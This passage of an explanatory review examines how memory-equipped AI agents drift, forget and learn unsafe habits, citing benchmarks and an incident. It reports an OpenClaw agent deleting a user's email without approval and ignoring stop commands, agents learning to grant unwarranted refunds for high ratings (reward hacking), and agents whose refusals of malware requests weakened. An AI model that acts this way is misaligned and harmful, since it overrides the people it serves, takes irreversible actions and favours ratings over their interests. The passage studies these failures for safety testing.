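- facts that are no longer in the memory at session 50
- the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that are still in the memory
- answers at session 50 that give an outdated version of something that has changed
- facts lost because a different model took over writing the memory at session 30, compared with an identical run without the switch

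The table shows the results for five of the systems with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The first and third columns are percentages, and the other two are differences in percentage points.

| Memory system | Facts missing | Accuracy lost on stored facts | Outdated answers | Extra facts lost after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, with search | 0 | 37 | 54 | Not applicable |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
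| Summary rewritten after every session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Latest session plus a summary of the rest | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |

The system with the full history kept every fact, but its accuracy fell by 37 points because the search returned similar facts about other people instead. The agent given the latest session plus a summary was nearly always up to date on facts that had changed, but it had lost almost all the facts that hadn't. A retailer that tested this agent only on its newest rules would miss the loss and think the agent worked very well.

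The outdated answers matter for the retailer that changed its return period, but 54 per cent is probably too pessimistic for its case. In the main experiment, each changing detail had 24 versions, far more than most refund policies go through. In a longer test over 200 sessions, the full-history system gave the current version 97 per cent of the time when there had been six versions and 32 per cent when there had been 30. An agent should handle a rule that changes once a year much better than a price that changes every week.

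The model switch tested what happens when one model takes over notes written by another. Only the model writing the notes changed, not the one answering the questions. When GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, took over from GPT-6 Luna, the agent lost 18 points more of its stored facts than it would have without the switch. When Luna took over from GPT-4o-mini, the agent kept 21 points more. These are averages, and the effect varied widely between histories, with standard deviations of 25 and 30 points.

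Upgrading an agent's model can also damage its memory. When the memory held the latest session and a summary, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the newer Haiku 5.5 reduced stored facts by 64 points. Haiku 5.5 lost far more facts than its predecessor when it ran this kind of memory from the start, and it did the same with the memory it inherited. A test on the day of the switch would have missed the loss because the notes were still intact.

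Zhu and colleagues leave deliberate memory resets to future work, so their benchmark has no figures for them, but one history included an accidental reset. After session 24, a single update to the notebook GPT-4o-mini was keeping deleted 86 notes and left five. The notebook had grown back to 126 notes by session 50, so the loss could not be seen from its size. But when the researchers asked for the user's favourite cosmetics brand, the agent named one that the user's old roommate liked.

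The histories are synthetic, and most of the questions ask directly for a name or a number. Accuracy was lower when the agent had to use the same fact in a task, such as writing an email to the user's nutritionist, so the scores are more likely to understate forgetting than to exaggerate it. In most of the failed tasks the agent produced something that looked finished, and it asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority. The scores also don't measure whether an agent that remembers everything has learned the wrong rule from it.

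### Goals and stated preferences

An agent can also stop pursuing a goal that is still in its context. Researchers call this goal drift, and they identify it by comparing the agent's behaviour with the goal in its standing instructions.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether agents drift because the goal gets further away as the context grows and the model gives it less weight. The researchers replaced a whole phase of the agent's work with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was low, so distance alone didn't explain it. They then kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. Drift was higher, especially for the agents that had drifted more in the original experiment. They concluded that agents drift mainly because they continue the pattern of what came before. The evidence is somewhat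 indirect, since random sentences aren't the decisions that an agent would be copying. Still, it suggests that a retailer should worry more about what is in the agent's history than about how long it is.

Newer models seem to resist pressure better but can pick up drift from other agents' records. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models largely kept to this goal when the researchers pushed them to abandon it, but when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. Experiments with emergency-room triage suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setting, so it may differ for refunds. Still, an employer that moves to a stronger model and keeps the old agent's records can't rely on the new model to notice what went wrong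 in them.

The same paper warns that agents that strongly resist drift may also be harder for people to correct. The refund agent should be able to change when an employee corrects it, so minimising drift is the wrong goal here too.

The evidence on stated preferences is thinner. *Preference Drift in AI Agents*, an article in a management review, gives a second-hand account of an experiment in which some models worked in a collaborative setting, while others did repetitive work and received repeated rejections with no useful explanation. The attitudes that the models expressed shifted with the conditions, and the shift could carry over into later sessions through files in which agents save their working methods. The article adds that this doesn't require felt preferences, because a model may simply be continuing the way people write about such work. A change in the attitudes a model expresses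 is also not yet drift in its work. If the refund agent's replies contained complaints about repetitive tickets but its refunds were the same as before, it wouldn't have drifted on refunds.

### An instruction lost when the context was condensed

An incident outside the laboratory shows how an agent can lose an instruction altogether. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email without permission. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

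Her real inbox was much bigger and filled the context. The software then performed compaction, replacing earlier text with a shorter version so that the agent could keep working. Yue believes her instruction disappeared at that point. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that she had given it only in the chat. If it had been in the agent's memory file, it would have survived. She twice told the agent to stop, but it kept going, so she ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

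The accounts differ on how much damage the agent did. Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of messages, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete email and attributes the whole account to Yue. The explanation of the cause also comes from Yue, and she was not certain of it. Before the incident, she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but she said afterwards that she might have missed one.

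Under her instruction, the probability of the agent deleting email without approval should have been zero, so by that standard its behaviour changed completely. Whether this was drift depends on how long the change lasted. If the session ends the same day, it is a single failure, however serious. But when an agent runs for months in one continuous session, a lost instruction is missing from every later task until somebody notices.

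The incident could also be mistaken for a simple change in incoming work, since the large inbox triggered it. To tell the two apart, Yue could have given the agent a copy of the same inbox and repeated her instruction after compaction. If the agent then waited for approval, the missing instruction would be the likely cause. If it still deleted messages, she would have to look for another cause, such as a leftover instruction to be proactive.

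Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called the move from the test list to her whole inbox a "rookie mistake". The mistake is easy to make after weeks of success. Those weeks were evidence that the agent could handle a small inbox, but it had never had to condense its context there, so the test could not have revealed the problem.

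After the incident the agent wrote the approval rule into its memory file. The rule should now survive compaction, but another successful run on the small inbox wouldn't show that the agent follows it. Yue would need to test the agent on an inbox large enough to fill the context again, preferably one made up of copied emails.

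## Bad habits learned from past success

Yue's agent went wrong after it lost an instruction, but an agent can also go wrong with its instructions intact, because of what it learns from its own successes. If its notes record which actions people rated highly, and people sometimes rate the wrong action highly, the agent can make a habit of that action.

### From a high rating to an unwanted refund

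Suppose the retailer's agent also answers general questions, and customers rate each conversation out of 100. The agent counts a rating of 90 or more as a success. In its first months it refunds 400 customers who have a right to their money back, and 380 of them give it 90 or more. In another 400 conversations it explains a policy, often to people who hoped for a different answer, and only 200 give it 90 or more. The harm then develops in five steps:

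1. The agent saves each conversation with its rating.
2. It condenses the records into a rule: "Refunds succeed 95 per cent of the time, explanations 50 per cent."
3. A customer asks how exchanges work, and the rule enters the context.
4. The agent offers a refund that the customer didn't ask for.
5. The customer is delighted and gives it 100, and the agent saves another success.

In symbols, the agent has learned to choose the action a with the highest past success rate:

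s(a) = high ratings after action a ÷ number of times the agent took action a

This formula doesn't include the ticket. All 400 refunds went to people who were entitled to them, but the rule has lost that condition. More experience won't restore it, because customers also like refunds they aren't entitled to. The ratings don't reflect what the refunds cost the retailer either, so the agent could follow the rule for years without any feedback against it.

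Shao and colleagues use a similar refund example to introduce the term misevolution, which describes an agent learning from its own work in unintended ways that lead to undesirable or harmful results. They call it deployment-time reward hacking when the agent exploits a shortcut that earns good ratings but works against the customer or the company.

An attacker could plant such a rule, but it can also arise without one. In the example, every customer gave an honest rating, and the agent wrote the rule itself. Having the rule in its context is enough to change the agent's behaviour, without any retraining. This also makes the problem harder to prevent. Developers can add examples of safe behaviour to a model's training data, as Shao and colleagues point out, but nobody selects the cases that an agent meets at work.

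Useful warnings can disappear in the same way. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a memory that keeps whatever helped to complete tasks will gradually lose notes about safety. For example, a note to check that the customer really placed the order prevents fraud but rarely earns a high rating. If the agent deletes its lowest-rated notes to save space, this one may be among the first deleted, and later versions of the memory will contain no trace of it.

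### Choosing what scored well

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, using Qwen2.5-72B for both the customers and the agent. Each customer opened with one sentence about a faulty product, a service problem or a company policy, and had instructions not to ask for a refund. The agent received each action's past success rate, along with examples of past successes and failures, and chose an action such as explaining, exchanging or refunding. An evaluator scored the reply, and the score went into the agent's memory.

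The researchers gave the agent ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then linked refunds with high ratings.

Round 60 has no special significance. With ten queries, a single answer moves the result by 10 percentage points, and in another simulated history the result could collapse earlier, later or not at all. How biased the evaluator was is also unclear. The paper's printed evaluator instructions for this simulation concern a drone sale and give high scores only to a sales representative who lies about the product. But the simulation does show that the change can be abrupt. A retailer that tested this agent at round 50 and found nothing wrong would have had no warning of the change ten rounds later.

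For a more controlled test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, building 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In the customer service cases, for instance, the instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had scored well over what served the user or the company. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Of the seven models, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often.

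These cases show that a few misleading successes can outweigh knowledge the model already has, such as the fact that a gunshot wound is an emergency. The percentages don't estimate how often workplace agents misbehave, because the researchers chose six experiences that favoured the wrong action. A real agent with thousands of notes may rarely retrieve such a one-sided set.

The paper reports no unsafe answers from agents without memory, which probably exaggerates the difference between agents with and without it. An AI judge and a human assessed the answers, and the AI judge was told to decide whether the agent's memory had led it to an inappropriate decision. If the judge got the same question about agents without memory, it could hardly have answered yes.

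*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on 11 newer models, again with 40 cases. This time, ten of the models gave unsafe answers in 40 to 80 per cent of the sales cases even without memory. The table shows five models' percentages of unsafe answers without and with memory.

| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
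|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Qwen3-Max | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 |

Averaged over all 11 models and four fields, unsafe answers rose from 12.5 per cent without memory to 66 per cent with it, compared with 72 per cent with memory in the earlier study. Nearly all of that difference comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, since the other ten models averaged 73 per cent. The newer models were therefore no safer as a group, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completely unaffected, so giving a model a memory doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

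With only ten cases in each field, small differences between models mean little. But a rise from 0 to 100 per cent in customer service is far too large to be chance, and it happened with at least five of the 11 models (the four in the table and GLM-4.7). The test is not an independent check, though, because Shanghai AI Laboratory was behind both studies and Shao is an author of both. The newer study also used an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assess the answers.

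Neither set of cases involved a commercial workplace agent. In products such as Asana's, colleagues can inspect and delete the notes, and most feedback comes from employees rather than customers. Employees may know the refund policy, but they can also reward the wrong behavior, for example by thanking an agent for skipping a slow check. The results are a good reason to test products for this habit, but they can't show how many have it.

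### How biased feedback adds up

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, addresses some of these weaknesses. It mixed correct and misleading notes in the same memory, so the models had a chance to notice the conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the notes, and GPT-5.2 and human reviewers checked them. Most misleading notes were largely accurate but left out a warning or treated one experience as a general rule.

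The benchmark has 108 cases in seven fields, including customer service, health and finance. Each case runs for three rounds of related questions, and each answer is added to the memory before the next round. In half of the runs, a simulated user also gave biased feedback, praising risky shortcuts and criticising safe answers that took time or money. The table shows the percentage of answers the judge considered unsafe.

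| Model | No feedback, round 1 | No feedback, round 3 | Biased feedback, round 1 | Biased feedback, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49 | 59 | 49 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 55 | 66 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 63 | 69 | 77 |
| Average of all nine models | 76 | 75 | 76 | 86 |

The high figures in round 1 come mostly from notes that the researchers put in the agent's memory before it had learned anything for itself. The effect of feedback shows in round 3, when the average was 86 per cent with biased feedback and 75 per cent without it. On average, adding the agent's own answers to the memory made little difference over three rounds, and the harm came from the biased feedback. GPT-5 was the safest of the nine models at the start, but it got worse fastest, and after two rounds of feedback its score was close to those of the other two models in the table.

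A control without memory supports the claim that the notes matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 21 to 32 per cent of the questions unsafely when it had no memory, compared with 55 to 67 per cent when it had a memory but received no feedback.

The benchmark's other 83 cases are less convincing. In these, agents carry out tasks with tools such as email, and many failures involve private details reaching the wrong person. Qwen3-32B failed 78 per cent of first-round tasks without memory and 77 per cent with it, so the tasks were hard for this model to do safely even without memory. Biased feedback still affected some models. GPT-5's failure rate rose from 65 to 87 per cent over three rounds with biased feedback, but only from 65 to 69 per cent without it.

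GPT-5.2 judged all the answers and matched human labels about 96 per cent of the time on a sample of 50, so judging errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as GPT-5's. But an answer could count as unsafe just for failing to warn about a risk, so a rate of 78 per cent doesn't mean that most answers would have caused harm.

### Refusals that weaken

Agents can also become less safe even when nobody has rewarded unsafe behavior. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 ordinary software problems three times and condense what it learned into strategies. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious software from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, first without and then with those strategies in its context.

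Without the strategies, the agent refused 159 of the 160 harmful requests (99.4 per cent) and completed one (0.6 per cent). With them, it refused 87 (54.4 per cent) and completed 33 (20.6 per cent). In the remaining 40 cases, the agent didn't refuse, but its code didn't count as a successful attack.

When the researchers added the strategies, they also added an instruction inviting the agent to learn from earlier successful tasks and use that experience. Some of the fall in refusals may be due to this instruction or to the longer prompt, so the result alone doesn't prove that the content of the notes was responsible. An employer that installs such an agent with such a prompt gets fewer refusals whatever the cause. The comparison also covers only one agent with one model.

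*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. The agents gathered their own experience from harmless web and household tasks, so nobody wrote the memories by hand. Safety fell for all seven models on all three tests. The researchers then replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each of four models carried out on BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser.

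| Model | No experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer prompt had little effect, so most of the increase must have come from what the notes contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again the safest model in the table, but this time it got worse, so its perfect score on the 40 cases doesn't mean that memory can't affect it.

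To find the cause, the researchers read the cases in which an agent behaved safely without experience but unsafely with it. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, half involved ordinary procedures for completing tasks. Another 45 per cent involved steps that were harmless where the agent learned them but risky in the new setting, as lighting a stove can be in a household task. In the rest, the notes mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could finish a harmful task it had previously failed.

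The notes came from completed tasks, so they contained plenty of advice on how to proceed but almost none on when to stop. A refund agent that learns only from completed refunds would have the same gap. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. In the tests where agents kept learning as they worked, safety fell early and didn't recover. The sudden collapse at round 60 followed a different pattern, so an employer can't assume that the problem will always appear immediately or always appear late.

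Changing an agent's workflow can also weaken its refusals. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, the system that searches for better workflows, on harmless programming tasks. The winning workflow wrote three solutions and selected one, which would not have looked suspicious to a reviewer. On the malware requests, refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent and harmful completions rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The selection step tended to choose the most detailed solution, which is sensible for ordinary code, but for malware this meant choosing a working attack over a harmless imitation.

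Learning doesn't always make agents less safe. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and attacked them with 30 instructions hidden on web pages. Attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded 33 per cent of the time, down from 53 per cent with the original file, and none of the four models did worse. This is probably because much of the discussion on Moltbook was about security. With only 30 attacks, the changes for two of the models amount to one attack each. Still, the experiment suggests that what an agent reads and gets rewarded for matters more than whether it learns.

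### Tools that agents make and use again

An agent that writes its own tools can repeat a mistake without any misleading rating. Suppose it writes a script that shares a file by creating a public link. This is fine for an event poster, but if the agent uses the same script for a draft financial report, anyone with the link can read the report. Shao and colleagues give this pair of tasks as one of five realistic examples. In another, an agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records and left in the ages and postcodes, which someone might still use to identify the patients.

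The main experiment had 25 pairs of tasks, each designed around a known type of software vulnerability. In each pair, the agent could make a tool for a harmless task and then received a similar task with a security risk. For example, it unpacked an ordinary archive and then one that might contain a file path crafted to overwrite something outside the destination folder. On average, the eight models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, with rates from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. Sometimes the tool was insecure. In other cases the tool was sound, but the agent left out a necessary check when using it.

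Liu and colleagues repeated this with 25 cases and found lower failure rates, from 24 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 56 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, with an average of 43 per cent across the 11 models. Newer models seem to be better, although the newer study counted a failure only if the agent reused its stored tool, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in the memory cases but failed 40 per cent of these 25, so an employer can't use a model's result on one kind of learning to predict its result on another.

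Both experiments lack a useful baseline. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before the agents started learning, but it had to be zero because the agents had no stored tools to reuse. A better baseline would be how often the same models write equally insecure code from scratch. The earlier study's instructions also offered rewards for creating helpful tools and a million dollars for solving the task, with no mention of security. The experiments still show that agents reuse tools in riskier settings without checking them properly, and that such failures are common even with leading models.

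Agents were worse at checking tools that other people had made. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. The highest refusal rate was only 7.3 per cent, partly because the instructions told the models to rely mainly on the project's description and use the code only for reference. In Liu and colleagues' version of the test, newer models given no security warning still accepted between 82 and 95 per cent of the malicious projects.

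### How well the fixes worked

The easiest fix is to tell the agent to be careful. Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently. In the workflow's selection step, they added an instruction to consider safety. They also gave extra safety training to a model that had retrained itself. The table shows their results as percentages.

| Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the fix |
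|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: malware requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Coding agent: malware requests completed | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| The 40 cases: unsafe answers | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| New workflow: malware requests completed | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |
| Retrained model: safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.8 |

Every fix helped, but none restored the original level of safety. The instruction recovered only about a quarter of the coding agent's lost refusals. The researchers propose scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities and checking it again before an agent uses it in a new setting, but they didn't test this.

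A similar reminder had inconsistent effects on newer models. In Liu and colleagues' 40 cases, it cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 66 to 53 per cent. With GPT-5.2, it cut the rate from 100 per cent to zero in sales but left it at 100 per cent in customer service. With two other models, the rate in sales rose from 80 to 100 per cent. A retailer using GPT-5.2 that tested the reminder only on sales questions could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved and let the agent handle refunds.

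Warnings worked much better against malicious software projects. With a warning, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of accepting them fell from 95 to 3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86 to 3, so these models could recognise many of the dangers once warned. The same warning had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reused its own tools.

Xie and colleagues had more success with a tool that lets the agent correct misleading notes before it answers. In the question cases, the agent could also search the web to check the notes. After three rounds with biased feedback, the average rate of unsafe answers was 50 per cent, compared with 86 per cent without these tools. But most models got worse at spotting misleading notes over the rounds, so the correction tool may help less in an agent that has worked for months.

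Another option is to store examples of refusals alongside the successes. Zhao and colleagues found that this largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the memory also contained harmful tasks that an agent had carried out. However, the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks because they had learned to refuse too often. For example, a retailer that filled its agent's memory with rejected refund claims could stop unwanted refunds but also cause the agent to reject valid claims, such as those for broken kettles.

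## Information carried from one task into another

An agent's memory can cause harm even when every note in it is accurate and no rating was misleading. Suppose the refund agent correctly records that a customer, Ann Taylor, is disputing a charge because someone stole her card. A month later, Anna Taylor asks why her refund is late. The search returns the note about Ann because the names and subjects are similar, and the agent writes to Anna about the stolen card.

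Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied failures of this kind, in which ordinary use fills the memory without an attacker. They divide each failure into a precondition, a trigger and a violation. The precondition is that the memory returns information that seems relevant but isn't safe to use in this task. The trigger is the new task, and the violation is the agent's use of that information in its answer. In their main example, a medical practice's assistant stores notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later Patient B, who is also diabetic, asks about medication, and the assistant includes details from Patient A's records in its reply.

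Since the violation can't happen without the precondition, its probability is a product:

P(violation) = P(risky note retrieved) × P(misuse, given that note)

Suppose the refund agent retrieves a risky note on 2 per cent of tickets in February and 10 per cent in June, and misuses one in five of those notes in both months. Its violation rate rises from 0.4 to 2 per cent because it has more risky notes to retrieve, even though it handles them no worse than before.

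### Leaks, old facts and merged records

Most of the study's printed examples come from an invented university registrar's office, where many students have similar names and circumstances. In one, Michael Johnson asks the agent for proof of his graduation status. The agent's memory retrieves a message written to Michelle Johnston, whose approval depended on finishing her autumn courses, and the agent reuses the wording almost unchanged for him. In another, the agent tells a student who is about to graduate that she still needs 75 credits. The retrieved note says that a different student had transferred 45 credits, and the researchers suspect that the agent subtracted this from the 120 needed for a degree.

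Outdated facts can mislead the agent even when they concern the right person. According to one note, a student would need 29 more credits after spring 2023. When the student asked about graduating after spring 2024, the agent gave the same number. The agent can also reuse an old approval. When a student asked it to confirm a waiver of a course requirement, it declared the waiver fully approved, repeating a decision already in its memory. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from "activation authority", which is permission for a stored item to influence a later decision. The registrar's agent had good reason to keep a record of the earlier approval, but that record didn't authorize it to approve anything new.

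Summaries can also introduce statements that no original record contains. If the retailer's agent condensed its notes on the two Taylors into "A. Taylor has a stolen card and a late refund", each half would be true, but of a different person. If a reviewer later deleted Ann's original ticket, the summary would still mention her stolen card.

The fourth mechanism affects agents with access to a computer. In the study's example, a developer asks for a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent saves a note on how to do it. Weeks later, the agent follows the note and exposes login credentials. The researchers suggest this happens because safety instructions have less influence in a longer context and because routine work involving credentials makes exposing them look normal. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues) reports a related effect in personal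 assistants, where harmless facts about a user led models to treat harmful requests as legitimate.

### Why counting violations misleads

Counting violations month by month is an unreliable way to detect this problem, because the count can rise even when an agent carries no information between tasks. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The mailbox held 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. Violations rose as the crisis approached, both for the agent with memory and for one without it. The agent without memory carried nothing from one email to the next, so its trend must have come from the emails, which were becoming more frequent and more sensitive.

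The agent with memory still committed more violations than the one without, which suggests that memory did harm. But even if the gap widened, that wouldn't prove that the harm grew as the memory did, because sensitive emails may give a memory of any size more chances to cause violations. A retailer would face the same difficulty in January, when Christmas returns bring more disputes and angry customers.

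### The same questions at every stage

The researchers therefore kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory:

1. They reset the agent and emptied its memory.
2. They replayed the first ℓ messages of the stream, so that the agent built up the notes it would have had at that point.
3. They froze this memory and gave the agent 40 probes, which are fixed test messages, in read-only mode.
4. They gave the same probes to the same model without any memory.
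5. They repeated the procedure with larger values of ℓ, in steps of 200 messages.

Read-only mode keeps the test from changing what it measures, because an agent that could store the probes would remember them the next time. The run without memory shows which answers the model would have got wrong anyway.

For each probe x, let U(x, ℓ) be 1 if the answer with memory is unsafe because of something in the memory and the answer without memory is safe. Otherwise it is 0. The memory-induced violation rate is the average over all n probes:

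q(ℓ) = [U(x₁, ℓ) + … + U(xₙ, ℓ)] ÷ n

Suppose the retailer runs 40 probes on its refund agent, and without memory the agent answers four of them unsafely.

| Tickets in memory | Unsafe with memory | Of these, also unsafe without memory | Caused by memory | q(ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 ÷ 40 = 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 1 | 12 | 12 ÷ 40 = 0.30 |

The example also shows that q leaves out the unsafe answers that memory repairs. At 5,000 tickets, memory has made 12 safe answers unsafe but repaired three of the four that were unsafe without it, so the total number of unsafe answers has risen by nine, from four to 13. An employer that wants to know whether memory makes the agent safer overall should report both the number of newly unsafe answers and the net change.

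*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models invented personal profiles averaging 147 facts each and asked them to write messages to people such as doctors, landlords and employers. Each fact was appropriate to share in some messages but not in others. As GPT-5 went from one task to 40, the share of facts it had leaked at least once rose from 0.1 to 9.6 per cent. With five attempts at every task, the share reached 25.1 per cent.

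That measure would rise even for a model whose behaviour never changed. If such a model had a constant 0.25 per cent chance of leaking a particular fact in each task, the chance of at least one leak in 40 tasks would be 1 − 0.9975⁴⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The measure helps estimate how much of a person's information will eventually get out, but it can't show that an agent is becoming less careful. A separate experiment in the same paper provides better evidence of that, because violations rose steadily when the researchers put more personal facts in the memory.

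### Which memories did worst

Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared eight memory designs on the registrar's messages, a similar set from an invented medical practice, and Enron mailboxes. The two invented sets had about 4,000 messages each. Violations usually rose as the memory grew, at a rate that depended heavily on the design. The table shows five of the eight designs. The two middle columns show scores from 0 to 1, which the researchers assigned based on how each design works rather than on its safety results.

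| Memory design | Reliance on similarity search | Summaries among retrieved notes | Violation rate reached on the invented streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent items only | 0 | 0 | About 0.1–0.2, with no upward trend |
| Everything, searched by similarity | 1.0 | 0 | About 0.3–0.5 |
| Search weighted by similarity, recency and importance | 0.7 | 0.15 | About 0.3–0.5 |
| Each item stored with its own summary | 0.8 | 0.8 | About 0.3–0.5 |
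| A tree of notes, with summaries on the branches | 0.8 | 0.45 | About 0.3–0.5 |

The researchers blame both broad search and summarising, but their results better support broad search as the explanation. The design that searches everything retrieves no summaries and is still among the worst, and the one that weighs similarity against recency retrieves few. Summaries may still make things worse, but the eight designs differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show by how much.

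A memory that keeps only recent items looks safer because it holds less that could leak. The study's main experiments did not measure how useful each design was. For the retailer, such a memory might keep Ann Taylor's stolen card out of Anna's reply, but it would also lose old facts that still matter, as a similar design did in AgingBench.

On the Enron mailboxes the rates were lower, about 0.05 to 0.15, with the same upward trend and the same ranking of designs. These lower rates are probably closer to those in real offices, because the invented streams deliberately contain overlapping patients and students with similar names.

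The researchers also shuffled the messages to test whether their order mattered. When they shuffled blocks of 50 messages, keeping the order within each block, the trend largely remained. When they shuffled every message individually, several designs still got worse as the memory grew, although the tree design's rate fell substantially. The accumulated contents of the memory therefore mattered more than the order in which they arrived, so an employer who restricts the agent to easy cases in its first months probably wouldn't prevent the problem later.

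The final experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, a similar agent that also keeps its memory in text files. Each of the 20 probes was a realistic developer task in which a note the agent had written earlier led it towards exposing credentials. The researchers kept the note the same but surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer work. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, in seven combinations of model and agent.

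Violations rose in all seven. Haiku 4.5 got worse fastest and Opus 4.6 changed least, but the choice of agent mattered too. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 (two of 20 probes) on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 (six of 20) on SecLaw. None of the agents pointed out the unsafe behaviour, so an employer can't rely on the agent to report it.

The experiment doesn't show why the extra text did harm. The text both lengthened the context and filled it with routine technical work, so either of the researchers' two explanations could be right. Zhao and colleagues attributed the loss of safety in their own agents to the content of the notes, so length may not be the whole explanation here either. Repeating the experiment with 20,000 tokens of recipes would help separate the effects of length and content.

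### How far to trust the rates

The 40 probes were messages meant to bring out this kind of failure, so a rate of 0.4 means that memory spoiled 16 of them, not that 40 per cent of a registrar's emails would go wrong. Each probe moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between designs mean little.

A bigger problem is the judge. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.5 label the answers, and then had a human check 855 pairs of answers with and without memory. The judge found all 81 violations that the human attributed to memory, but it reported another 80 that the human rejected. Precision, the share of reported violations that were real, varied widely between the streams:

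| Stream | Pairs checked | Reported by the judge | Confirmed by the human | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practice | 417 | 93 | 58 | 0.62 |
| University registrar | 252 | 59 | 17 | 0.29 |
| Enron | 186 | 9 | 6 | 0.67 |

If these samples are typical, a reported rate of 0.4 would correspond to about 0.25 at the medical practice and 0.12 at the registrar's office. A common mistake was to count it as a leak when the agent sent a person their own data. At least one of the paper's printed examples seems to contain this mistake. A student asks for verification of her average grade, and the judge counts the agent's reply as a breach of confidentiality because it states the grade.

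Al-Tawaha and colleagues acknowledge that the reported rates are upper limits, but argue that the trend is real because the judge's mistakes don't depend on how much is in the memory. This is less certain than they suggest, because the judge wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of safe answers from the agent without memory and 16.5 per cent from agents with it. If giving an agent memory makes the judge more likely to flag its safe answers, a larger memory might increase that likelihood further, and the judge's mistakes would then account for part of the rise. Breaking down those mistakes by memory size would show whether this happens.

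Two results support the main finding despite the judge's mistakes. The human labeled 83 of 855 answers unsafe without memory and 177 of 855 with it, so memory roughly doubled the number. In the experiment with OpenClaw and SecLaw, the researchers planted unique credentials and used software to search for them, so the judge's mistakes can't explain the rise there.

### Evidence from other studies

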